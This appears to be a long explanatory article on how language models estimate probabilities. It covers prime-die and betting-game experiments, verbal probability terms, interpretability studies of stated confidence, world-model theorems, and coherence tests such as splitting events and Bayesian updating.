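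In one scenario, a hospital worker named Sam may have burnout, anxiety or depression. The prompt gives the rate of each condition among staff on surgical wards, who make up 18% of the workforce, and among everyone else. Anxiety affects 13% of the first group and 10% of the second, so Sam's chance of having it is

0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%.

Burnout rates of 8% and 16% give Sam a 14.6% chance of burnout. When the multiple-choice question asked for the probability of anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. When it had to complete a sentence saying that Sam was "most likely to suffer from" one of the three, it assigned 99.08% to anxiety, although burnout is more likely. It then calculated both figures correctly but still concluded that anxiety had the higher rate.

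The point about stories does not justify this answer. The sentence has to be completed with the most likely condition, so putting nearly all the weight on one word is fine, but that word should have been "burnout". The comparison with the multiple-choice question is still not quite fair. That question requires one weighted average, while to complete the sentence the model has to calculate three and compare them before producing the next word. This extra arithmetic may account for part of the gap.

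The simpler scenarios don't have this problem. When a person chose at random between options A and B, and the prompt called them equally likely, the ten models gave A between 72% and 99%. With six options, they gave A between 24% and 79% instead of the correct 17%. Llama 3.3 70B weighted the outcomes of a single roll of a fair six-sided die almost equally, but its weighting shifted once the prompt mentioned an earlier roll, even though earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Similarly, most models favoured the most likely outcome in coin problems until the prompt mentioned an earlier set of flips, though their multiple-choice answers mostly stayed accurate.

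Formatting can distort the measurement. In the hospital scenarios, an average of 25% of Mistral Small 24B's probability went to tokens that were not on the list of conditions, often to an asterisk that would have started a diagnosis in bold.

### Words in place of numbers

When a model answers "unlikely" instead of giving a number, the reader has to supply the number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

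On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. They agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but this is weak evidence because the prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 in almost those terms. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word more than most, with some placing it near zero and others near fifty.

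Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to give higher numbers than people. The difference looked slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider this only suggestive. If a model also uses the same scale to turn its estimates into words, a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may assume a lower risk than the model estimated.

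Models were more coherent than people in one respect. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, the numbers assigned to them should add up to 100. They added up to 85 for people and about 96 for models.

The researchers also tested whether models preserve an estimate when they put it into words. They gave a model a number and asked for a word or short phrase, then gave it that phrase in a separate request and asked for a number. They did this 150 times with each model. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points.

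| Model | Average error (points) | Different numbers in the final replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 8 |

Some error is unavoidable when a model uses so few numbers. With 15 evenly spaced values, a perfectly consistent model would still be off by about 1.7 points on average, so GPT-5.5's real inconsistency is under 3 points. Mistral 7B's final numbers were not significantly closer to the original ones than if the two sets had been paired at random. Larger models in a family usually did better. Models such as GPT-5.5 may have reasoned before replying, so answers given without reasoning could be less consistent.

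An error of 4.5 points is small for most uses but larger than the gap between 16.8% and 14.4%. A fixed list of phrases with ranges can also hide that gap. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten such labels, and both figures fall under "Really unlikely" (0.1–0.2). The list also has no label for exactly 50%. A model with no better estimate would have to choose between "Less than even" and "Better than even", so its answer wouldn't reveal a 50-50 default.

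### When a model forms its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) looks inside networks to test whether a model works out the confidence behind these ratings only when asked for it, or earlier and stores the result. The experiments mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer without reasoning. The network's activity at the line break can't depend on the request, which comes later.

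The researchers found a usable confidence signal at the line break. Adding an activity pattern typical of high confidence there raised the rating, and adding one typical of low confidence lowered it. Doing the same at the next token had no effect. In the most convincing test, the researchers copied the activity at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The signal mattered at the line break around layers 21 to 26, and at the last token before the rating from about layer 30. This order is consistent with the network storing the signal first and retrieving it later.

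Kumaran and colleagues also stopped the last token from drawing on particular parts of the text. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. This is good evidence that the stored signal plays a part, although most ratings stayed the same. With a longer prompt, the same cut made no difference, perhaps because the signal also travelled through the tokens in between. The researchers think storage is the main route in the settings they studied, but allow for others. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in most tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

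The stored signal contained information beyond the next-token probabilities. Measures based on the weights of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while activity at the line break explained up to 38%.

These experiments concern a model rating an answer it has already given. When someone asks for the chance of rolling a prime, the probability is the answer, so the experiments don't show when the network forms it. They are more relevant to a follow-up question such as "How sure are you of that 0.168?", because the reply may draw on a signal that the network stored just after writing the number.

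### Whether the stated number matches the internal signal

A stored signal can affect a model's confidence rating even when it is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that push stated confidence too high in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced its answer with the correct one, and kept the cases where its confidence then dropped sharply. Comparing the versions with wrong and correct answers pointed to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the network's preference for high ratings over low ones.

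These components may not be specific to overconfidence. In the cases the researchers kept, the model rated its own wrong answer above the correct one, so the components could simply reflect the model's estimate of whether an answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them did improve calibration. On one set of questions, the average gap between Qwen2.5-3B's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.11. For Llama 3.2 3B, the adjustment that reduced this gap the most, to 0.018, gave a worse Brier score, which measures the error in individual ratings, than one that left a gap of 0.063.

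Changing a model's internal features can also change the wording of its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) identifies features in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B that promote expressions of certainty or uncertainty. Strengthening twenty of the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the network contains better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. They used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated. The two probes relied on almost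 perpendicular directions in the network's activity, so one signal could change without the other.

That separation depends on how they measured it. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activity for high and low values, the two directions partly agreed if the model only rated its confidence, and were largely opposite if it also solved the problem. They have more direct evidence that stated confidence can change by itself. They could set Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on the same set of mathematics problems anywhere from 18% to 86% by adding a fixed pattern to its activity.

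*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also finds a gap between a model's internal activity and its stated probability in forecasts of real events. When an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A probe of its internal activity was about twice as well calibrated. But the researchers had fitted the probe to whether forecasts turned out correct, which helps set the scale of its estimates. The comparison shows that the model's internal activity contains useful information about accuracy, but not that the model had already computed a better probability than the one it stated.

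## Inferring a probability from the bets a model chooses

The betting version of the 1024-sided die question in *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* can be used to work out a model's implied probability. The prompt describes the model as a perfectly rational gambler who wants only to maximise its expected winnings, and gives it two bets on a single roll. Bet A pays 50 if the die lands on a prime, and bet B pays a different amount, y, if it lands on any other number. The model must reply with only the letter of the bet it prefers.

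One choice reveals little, so the post repeats the question with different values of y to find the tipping point, the payout at which the model switches from one bet to the other.

### From a tipping point to a probability

If p is the probability of a prime, bet A wins 50p on average and bet B wins y(1 − p). A player who maximises expected winnings switches when the two are equal:

50p = y(1 − p), so p = y / (50 + y).

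A player who knows that p is 172/1024 takes bet A while y is below about 10.1 and bet B above that. A player who estimates p with the simple prime formula, 1/ln n, switches at about 8.4, and one who believes p is 50% switches at 50.

In principle, bets can reveal differences that rounding hides, such as the one between a recalled count and the simple formula. If bet B pays 9, a player who recalled the count values bet A at 8.40 and bet B at 7.49, and so takes bet A. A player who used the formula values them at 7.21 and 7.70, and so takes bet B. This works only if the player chooses by comparing expected winnings.

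### What the models chose

The post is undated, but most of the models it names came out in 2025. All runs were at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never switched. It kept choosing bet B until the payout was about 0.005, which implies a probability of about 0.0001. At that point, bet A was worth 8.40 on average and bet B less than half a cent. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction, switching at payouts that implied too many primes. Mistral Large's results varied the most from run to run.

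Yet the same models' direct estimates were all close to the truth. Sonnet 4's implied probability is also hard to accept as a belief. Each face of the die has a chance of about 0.001, so anyone who knows that even one number on it is prime should think the chance of rolling a prime is at least about ten times what Sonnet 4's bets implied.

This small experiment used one event, one prompt wording and only a few runs per model, and repeated runs at temperature zero add little information. The prompt also printed bet B's payout to eight decimal places and bet A's as a plain 50, which might affect a quick comparison. The method assumes that each model switches bets only once as y rises. If a model switches back and forth, the result depends on which payouts the search tries, which could explain some of Mistral Large's variation.

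### Giving the models the missing facts

*Adding Facts and Watching LLMs Snap to Rationality*, a follow-up by the post's author, kosti, helps to locate the problem. It kept the ban on reasoning but added facts to the prompt one at a time: the probability of a prime, the probability of any other number, the expected winnings from bet A, and then those from bet B. After each addition, kosti measured the tipping point again.

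For most models, the tipping point became correct only when the prompt contained both expected values, not just the probability. When the prompt gives the correct probability, a wrong estimate about primes can't explain a model's bad bets. The model still has to multiply y by 0.832 and compare the result with 8.40 before it writes anything. It may fail at this, or it may not be comparing expected winnings at all. With both expected values in the prompt, it only has to pick the larger of two numbers.

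Two models from the LFM family were exceptions and found the right tipping point earlier. But when kosti switched to a die with 653 sides, one of them, LFM-7B, behaved much like the OpenAI models. With only three runs per model, differences between models may be due to chance. All the models found the exact tipping point when allowed to reason.

Newer models might bet much better without reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra can do far harder arithmetic in an immediate answer than these bets require. In a larger study, Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities predicted decisions well for highly capable models and less well for weaker ones.

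### Decision rules that look like beliefs

The original post suggests that the models that overestimated the chance of a prime were probably using a "50-50 heuristic". If that means they believed the chance was 50%, their direct estimates are evidence against it. The bets can't show whether they believed this, because a player can produce the same tipping point without using a probability.

A player who always takes the bet with the larger payout picks bet A when y is below 50 and bet B when y is above 50. The tipping point is 50, so the formula gives an implied probability of 50%. This player would switch at 50 even if bet A won only when the die landed on 1.

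By contrast, a player who always backs the likelier event takes bet B at every payout, however small, because most numbers on the die aren't prime. The search never finds a payout at which the player switches, so the implied probability ends up near zero. Sonnet 4's bets fit this rule well. Following it requires only the information that primes are less common than other numbers, which is consistent with a direct estimate near 17%.

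Both rules are extreme forms of something familiar from economics, an attitude to risk. Suppose a player values a payout of x at x to the power c. If c is 1, the player cares only about expected winnings. A lower c makes the player more cautious and a higher c makes it bolder. The tipping point is then

y = 50 × (p / (1 − p))^(1/c).

The player comes closer to always backing the likelier event as c shrinks towards zero, and to always taking the larger payout as c grows. The table shows what an observer using the formula for expected winnings would infer about several players.

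| Player | Tipping point | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true chance, maximises expected winnings | 10.1 | 16.8% |
| Uses 1/ln n, maximises expected winnings | 8.4 | 14.4% |
| Believes 50%, maximises expected winnings | 50 | 50% |
| Knows the true chance, cautious (c = ½) | 2.0 | 3.9% |
| Knows the true chance, bold (c = 2) | 22.5 | 31% |
| Always takes the larger payout | 50 | 50% |
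| Always backs the likelier event | None | Near 0% |

A player who knows the true chance can produce any implied probability between 0% and 50%, depending on its attitude to risk. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 may have overestimated how common primes are, or they may have had a good estimate and given too much weight to the payouts. An observer can infer a model's belief from its bets only by already knowing the model's decision rule.

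The prompt is meant to fix the rule for choosing bets by telling the model to maximise its expected winnings, but models may not follow this instruction. Models also differ widely in how willing they usually are to gamble. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure option. GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure option, and 0.2% of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o mini took it 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. When the two options were worth the same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 32% of the time and GPT-5 nano 14%, which suggests caution. Some of these models can reason before they reply, so their rates may differ when they answer immediately.

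A model's choice may also depend on the bets' letters or order. In the die game, the bet on a prime is always labelled A and listed first. A model that prefers to write "B" would never switch, so its choices would look the same as those of a model that always backs the likelier event. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports such effects in three open models that chose between two actions in a game against another player, replying with only a letter. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action 78% of the time. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when its label was Z than when it was W.

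Reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. In a version of the game whose payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, even after reasoning. Testers find the tipping point by adjusting the payouts until the model has little reason to prefer either bet, so the order of the bets may matter most at the payouts used to infer the probability.

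### Further runs that would separate belief from rule

The simplest change would be to replace the primes with an equally likely event that needs no knowledge of primes, such as rolling 172 or lower. A model that compares expected winnings but wrongly treats half of all numbers as prime should then switch at about 10, while one that picks the larger payout would still switch at 50. The follow-up that stated the probability in the prompt was a similar test, and its results suggest that picking the larger payout is at least part of the problem.

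A better design would make the payouts equal. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) traces the classic method for finding out what people believe to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Each event has a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the observer sees which tickets a person prefers. For the die, bet A could pay 50 for a prime and bet B could pay 50 for any number from 1 to k, with k varying between questions. A player who knows the true chance would switch from bet A to bet B at a k of about 172, one who uses the simple formula at about 148, and one who believes the chance is 50% at 512.

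When each bet pays either 50 or nothing, the model can't choose by the larger payout, and it should back the likelier event whatever its attitude to risk. It also has less arithmetic to do. If its implied probability then came close to its direct estimate, the decision rule would explain the odd results in the original game. If it still switched near 512, a belief near 50% would be much more plausible.

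Any such run should also vary the bets' labels and order. Foster used three pairs of letters as labels, assigned each pair to the actions both ways round, and listed the actions in both orders, which makes twelve versions of each question. A tester should look at the versions separately before averaging them, because a model that always picks the first-listed bet chooses each bet half the time on average, which could be mistaken for indifference at every payout.

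The tester could also describe the same odds in different ways. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) presents a single probability threshold as a bet, an insurance policy, a contract and several other decisions. For example, with a threshold of 16.8%, a person might stake 100 to win a profit of 495, or pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays out 595. A player who acts on one belief should switch between accepting and declining at the same threshold in every version. If that point changes with the description, the choices depend on something besides the belief.

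### Where the method comes from

The game is a simplified version of a method in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared under the title *General agents need world models*. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can't become good at a wide range of goals without learning a world model. A world model here means a set of probabilities for what happens next after each possible action.

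Their main result, Theorem 1, assumes a world with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities don't change over time, and the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal can have several steps to complete in order, and its depth is the number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is rational or that it works in any particular way inside.

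An observer can then estimate the probability P of any outcome of any action from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If rolling the die were one of the actions and a prime one of the outcomes, P would be 0.168. We can infer P more precisely from the choices of an agent that can handle more complicated goals. If the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible one, the error would be at most about 0.08 with goals of depth 50 and 0.02 with goals of depth 1000.

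The proof uses either-or goals. For the die, the agent might choose between rolling at most r primes in 50 rolls and rolling more than r. Rolling more than r is much more likely if r is 2, while rolling at most r is almost certain if r is 20. An agent that knows the true chance switches goals at r = 8, the median number of primes in 50 rolls, while one that believed the chance was 50% would switch at 25. The observer finds this switching point and infers the probability from it.

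This resembles the tipping point in the betting game, except that both halves of an either-or goal count equally as success, so neither offers a larger payout. The betting game keeps the event fixed and changes the payout, so an attitude to payouts can look like a belief about the event. In *Turns out general agents contain world models*, kosti describes the bet as a simplified example that does not follow the theorem's rules.

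The theorem would help little with a single roll in any case. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn the probabilities. Even if it is perfect at such goals, nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. Roughly, this is because an agent needs to know only that primes are in the minority to choose correctly between a prime and any other number on one roll of the die, not whether their share is 17% or 40%.

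Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that an observer can extract the probability from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The extracted value is also close to the truth because the agent is competent, so it describes the world more than the agent's opinion. They also offer a variation in which the agent has its own world model and acts nearly optimally according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own probabilities. But this assumes that the agent has beliefs and acts on them, which is in doubt for a language model that names a letter.

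Savage's approach has a similar weakness. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. But Richens and colleagues note that such a description might fit even an agent that acts at random.

#### Extensions in 2026

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which the original theorem does not allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to worlds that the agent can see only in part. The agent must now succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because it could succeed at least half as often just by flipping a coin between the two halves of every either-or goal. Its choices would then contain no information, so the method cannot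 infer a probability from a model that literally chooses 50-50.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An observer can offer a choice between two runs of identical outcomes, such as a single prime and several non-primes in a row. An agent that knows the true chance prefers nine non-primes in a row (19.1%) to one prime (16.8%), but prefers one prime to ten non-primes (15.9%). An agent that uses the simple formula keeps choosing the non-primes until the run reaches thirteen. The same choice would also make a fair bet with equal payouts, although a model that answers immediately might make its mistake in calculating the powers rather than in estimating the chance of a prime.

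In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, within a broad class of agents, any imperfect agent will fail badly at some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent on goals that depend on one probability at a time. For the die, with goals of depth 50 and an agent 90% as successful as the best, their limit on the error is about 0.03 instead of 0.08. However, their certificate compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so a tester couldn't issue one for an event whose probability nobody knows.

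### Whether higher stakes change stated confidence

The size of a model's bet can also measure its confidence. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this in a small pilot. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each answer was right. In half of the runs, these three also started with a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds.

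Betting barely improved accuracy, which was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without. With only nine runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.089). But the size of the stake was a useful signal.

| Stake (coins) | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

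Timing may explain part of this pattern. The models received their results after each round, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth. Their balances also grew, so they could place larger bets as their predictions improved.

A stake also can't be turned into a probability without knowing the bettor's rule for sizing bets. At even odds, a player who wants the highest expected balance should bet the maximum on its surest predictions until the money runs out. A player who wants the fastest long-term growth, with just one bet to place, should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of its money, where p is its probability of winning. At 75% confidence, that is half. In one round, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction, so its stakes didn't show which ones it trusted more.

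The pilot can't show whether stakes change stated confidence, because Todasco never asked the models for probabilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this directly. Models could answer a question or decline. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost a penalty, λ, that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. A model with confidence c gains on average from answering only if

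c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 9, for example, it should answer only if it is at least 90% confident.

The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. This was appropriate, because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But their decisions about whether to answer also barely changed, when a higher penalty should have made them answer less often. On a very hard set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%, well below the 91% or more needed to justify answering. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time.

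If these answers were read as bets, they would imply that the model was almost certain. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to answer regardless of the penalty, although Wang and colleagues allow that a model's decisions might reflect its real confidence better than its words do. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When the researchers instead used the formula to decide from each model's stated confidence whether it should answer, every model's score on the hard questions improved.

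## Tests that tell the routes apart

A test can separate two routes only if they give different answers. The table shows the answers several methods would give for the original die and for two other ranges of whole numbers, assuming the model divides correctly and doesn't round.

| Method | 1 to 1024 | 1 to 300 | 1025 to 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count of primes | 0.1680 | 0.207 | 0.134 |
| Stored share of primes up to 1000 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
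| Stored count of 168, divided by the number of sides | 0.164 | 0.560 | 0.164 |
| 1/ln n | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.136 |
| 1/(ln n − 1) | 0.1686 | 0.213 | 0.133 |
| "About one in seven" | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Stored share of primes up to 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50-50 default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the simple formula uses the midpoint of the range. The corrected formula subtracts its estimate of the number of primes up to 1024 from its estimate of the number up to 2048.

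For the original die, an answer of 0.168 matches both the exact count and the best-known stored share. The question therefore can't distinguish recall from computation, but it can distinguish both from the simple formula and the 50-50 default.

### Better questions about primes

A 300-sided die separates the routes better. There are 62 primes up to 300, so the true probability is 0.207, while the simple formula gives 0.175 and a stored share would still be 0.168. This question would also help to explain GPT-4o's answer of 0.144, because on 300 sides the formula gives 0.175 and a remembered "one in seven" still gives 0.143. It is less useful for confirming an exact count, because averaging the shares of primes up to 100 and up to 1000 gives 0.209, which is close to the true probability.

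The range from 1025 to 2048 contains 137 primes, so the probability that a number picked at random from it is prime is 0.134. A model that uses the share of primes up to 1000 will give an answer about 25% too high. The simple formula is almost right because this range leaves out the small numbers, where primes are more common.

A tester can distinguish a smooth formula from an exact count by asking about a range where primes are unusually sparse. There are no primes from 1328 to 1360, but the formula still gives about 0.139. An answer of 0 would rule out the formula, but it wouldn't prove that the model had checked the numbers, because it could have recalled this gap from lists of record gaps between primes.

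Any single answer could be a coincidence, so it is better to ask about dice of twenty or thirty different sizes and compare the errors. The simple formula is 15% too low for 300 sides and 14% too low for 1,024 and 1,500. A model with about that error at every size is probably using the formula or something very close to it, while one that is exact at 100 and 1,000 sides but poor in between is probably relying on stored facts.

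The tester can also describe primes without naming them, for example as numbers with exactly two divisors. If the model no longer answers correctly, its knowledge may depend on the word "prime". But it may instead have failed to recognise the description, an added step it must complete before it can use what it knows. The tester can also ask about numbers with exactly three divisors. Only the squares of primes qualify, and there are eleven of them up to 1024, so the probability is 0.011. A model that gives about 0.17 to both questions is responding to their general form.

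### What further tests predict

Six more tests require no special knowledge of primes and also work for other probability questions. The table shows the typical result for each route, using the simple formula as the example of an approximation.

| Test | Recall | Approximation | 50-50 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one number in the question | Right where the model has stored a fact, erratic elsewhere | Follows the number, with a steady error | 50% each time |
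| Ask for the opposite event | 83.2% | 85.6% | 50% |
| Split the event into four parts | Parts may not add up to the whole | 16.9% in total, against 14.4% for the whole | 200% in total |
| Reword the question | May fail if the wording is unfamiliar | Little change | 50% |
| Repeat the question | The same number nearly every time | Numbers close together | A peak at exactly 50% |
| Add meaningless tokens before the answer | No change for a single fact | Often more accurate | No change |

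Changing a number in the question is a useful test only if it noticeably changes the correct answer. The share of primes is 16.8% up to 1,000 and 16.7% up to 1,100, so a model that answers 17% for dice of both sizes hasn't necessarily ignored the change. The change can also unintentionally affect how familiar the number is. Going from 1,024 sides to 1,100 replaces a number that is very common in computing texts with one that is rare in them.

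Adding information that should not change the answer can also help tell the routes apart. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions and asked how confident it was in its answers. Adding evidence that belonged to a different question lowered its average confidence from 85% to 71%. Its accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so some of the lost confidence was justified. The change in confidence was harder to justify on school mathematics, where misleading evidence raised it from 74% to 93% while accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

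### Opposites and parts

The easiest test to run, and the easiest to pass, is to ask for the probability of the opposite event and check that the two answers add up to 1. A model that always answers 50% passes, and so does one that pulls its answers towards 50%. When Potash ran checks of this kind, the sums were typically within 0.02 of 1, even for models that failed the harder test of combining several probabilities.

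Splitting an event into more than two parts exposes a 50-50 default much better than splitting it into two. For the die, the tester can ask separately for the chance of a prime from 1 to 256, from 257 to 512, from 513 to 768 and from 769 to 1024. These ranges contain 54, 43, 38 and 37 primes, so the four probabilities should add up to 16.8%, whereas four default answers of 50% add up to 200%.

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes a system in which separate model components estimated the probabilities of different outcomes of the same event. When the question was which of four sectors would produce the largest stock market flotation by an American AI startup in 2026, the four probabilities added up to 250%. For the nationality of the next Booker Prize winner, three probabilities added up to 99.6%. The paper attributes totals near 100% to well-rehearsed ways of dividing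 up the possibilities, which suggests that a model can pass this test by knowing a familiar set of categories.

The tester has to look at the individual answers, because a total near 200% for four outcomes doesn't prove that each answer was 50%. In the same paper, several four-way questions about AI benchmarks had totals of around 200%, even where only one or two of the four answers were above 50%.

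A model that really is approximating can also fail this test. If it applies 1/ln n to the whole die, it gets 0.144. If it applies the same formula to the middle of each of the four ranges, its answers add up to 0.169, because the formula is more accurate on narrow ranges. The sum is 17% higher than the answer for the whole die, even though the model used one method throughout and never fell back on a default.

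The model may also interpret the two questions differently. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) studied Jev and Laya, two systems that return a probability for every option on a list. When asked what kind of answer "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" calls for, Laya gave "numeric" 97%. When the list had 50 narrower categories, Laya gave all the numeric ones together 0.3% and "sport" 94%. Jev gave "numeric" 71% in the first version and the numeric categories a total of 83% in the second. Across three sets of questions, making the two versions agree would have required moving 22–35% of Jev's probability and 42–69% of Laya's between categories.

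Some of these gaps come from how the data set categorizes requests. When a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave a 100% probability that the specific request was "pay bill". The data set puts that request under "banking", but Jev gave "banking" 0% and favored "utility". Multiplying the two answers gives "pay bill" a probability of 0%. Joy suggests that the everyday meaning of "utility" caused the mismatch, which is more about how to categorize the request than about what the customer wants. Joy also notes that claims about a model's internal beliefs would need further evidence.

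A tester should normally ask for the parts in separate chats, so that the model can't adjust each answer to fit the ones before it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the order of the questions substantially changed the probabilities models gave after seeing evidence, and affected models more than people.

### Rebuilding the whole from its parts

A more demanding version of the splitting test uses the law of total probability, by which a population's overall rate is the average of its groups' rates, weighted by group size. A model that can correctly state how often a drug works in younger and older patients, and how many of each there are, has enough information to calculate the overall rate.

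*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) gives an example of inconsistent counts. A model asked about the people in a survey might separately answer that there are 100 black men, 102 men who are not black, and 300 men in total. The first two counts should add up to the third, so the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the real numbers.

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, a 2026 paper by Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, applies this idea to leading models on several kinds of problem. The researchers repeatedly split a population in two until they had many small groups. They described each group to the model, asked for an estimate, and combined the estimates into a figure for the whole population. They compared the combined figures from coarse and fine splits with the model's direct estimate, and found widespread disagreement.

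When the models predicted how people would respond, the combined figure was often closer to real human data than the direct estimate. The paper calls this the "macro fallacy". The result suggests that the models had information about the groups that they didn't use when asked about everyone at once. The direct estimate probably came from another route, such as recalling a figure or giving a typical one.

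Combining doesn't always help, though. In one of Potash's questions, the chance that a fictional textile plant would close depended on whether a newspaper was careful. The chance that it was careful was 0.258. The plant's chance of closing was 0.114 if the paper was careful and 0.374 if not, so the overall chance was

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

When models had to work out all of these numbers from records in the prompt, the combined figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39–49% of the time, depending on the model. On one set of customer requests, combining answers reduced the accuracy of one of Joy's two systems, Jev, from 91% to 68%, but raised that of the other, Laya, from 23% to 44%.

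A mismatch shows that the direct answer and the parts came from different calculations, but not which is better. It is still a useful warning, because in Potash's results, answers that disagreed strongly with their own parts had two to five times the error of answers that agreed closely. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, since when two numbers disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### Updating on evidence

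The same approach works for new evidence. Suppose a model says that a pump has a 20% chance of a fault, and that an alarm would sound 90% of the time with a fault and 30% of the time without one. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' theorem gives a chance of

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43.

If the model answers 75% when asked directly, it did not get there by applying Bayes' theorem to its own three numbers.

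In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) had models choose between four fixed hypotheses. They compared the models' updated probabilities with those Bayes' theorem gives from the models' own starting probabilities and their own estimates of how well each hypothesis explained the evidence. Some of the ways they had models take in the evidence produced updates that almost exactly followed the theorem, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

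The rules of thumb often did better on the actual task than exact calculation from the model's own numbers. Chen and colleagues conclude that those numbers were wrong. In the pump example, if alarms actually sound only 5% of the time without a fault, the correct answer is 82%, so the model's direct answer of 75% is much closer than the 43% calculated from its own numbers. A model that fails a coherence test may therefore contain good information that its separate probability estimates don't capture.

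Filbry and colleagues ran a similar test on immediate answers, using a game of Twenty Questions about animals. The models chose the questions and kept a list of candidate animals with a probability for each. The researchers asked each model how likely each animal was to produce each reply, then checked whether its running probabilities followed from those estimates. They could do this without knowing the true figures, such as how many animals swim. With reasoning off, all five models' running probabilities drifted well away from what their estimates implied within a few questions. By the end, the models gave the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal player would have. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

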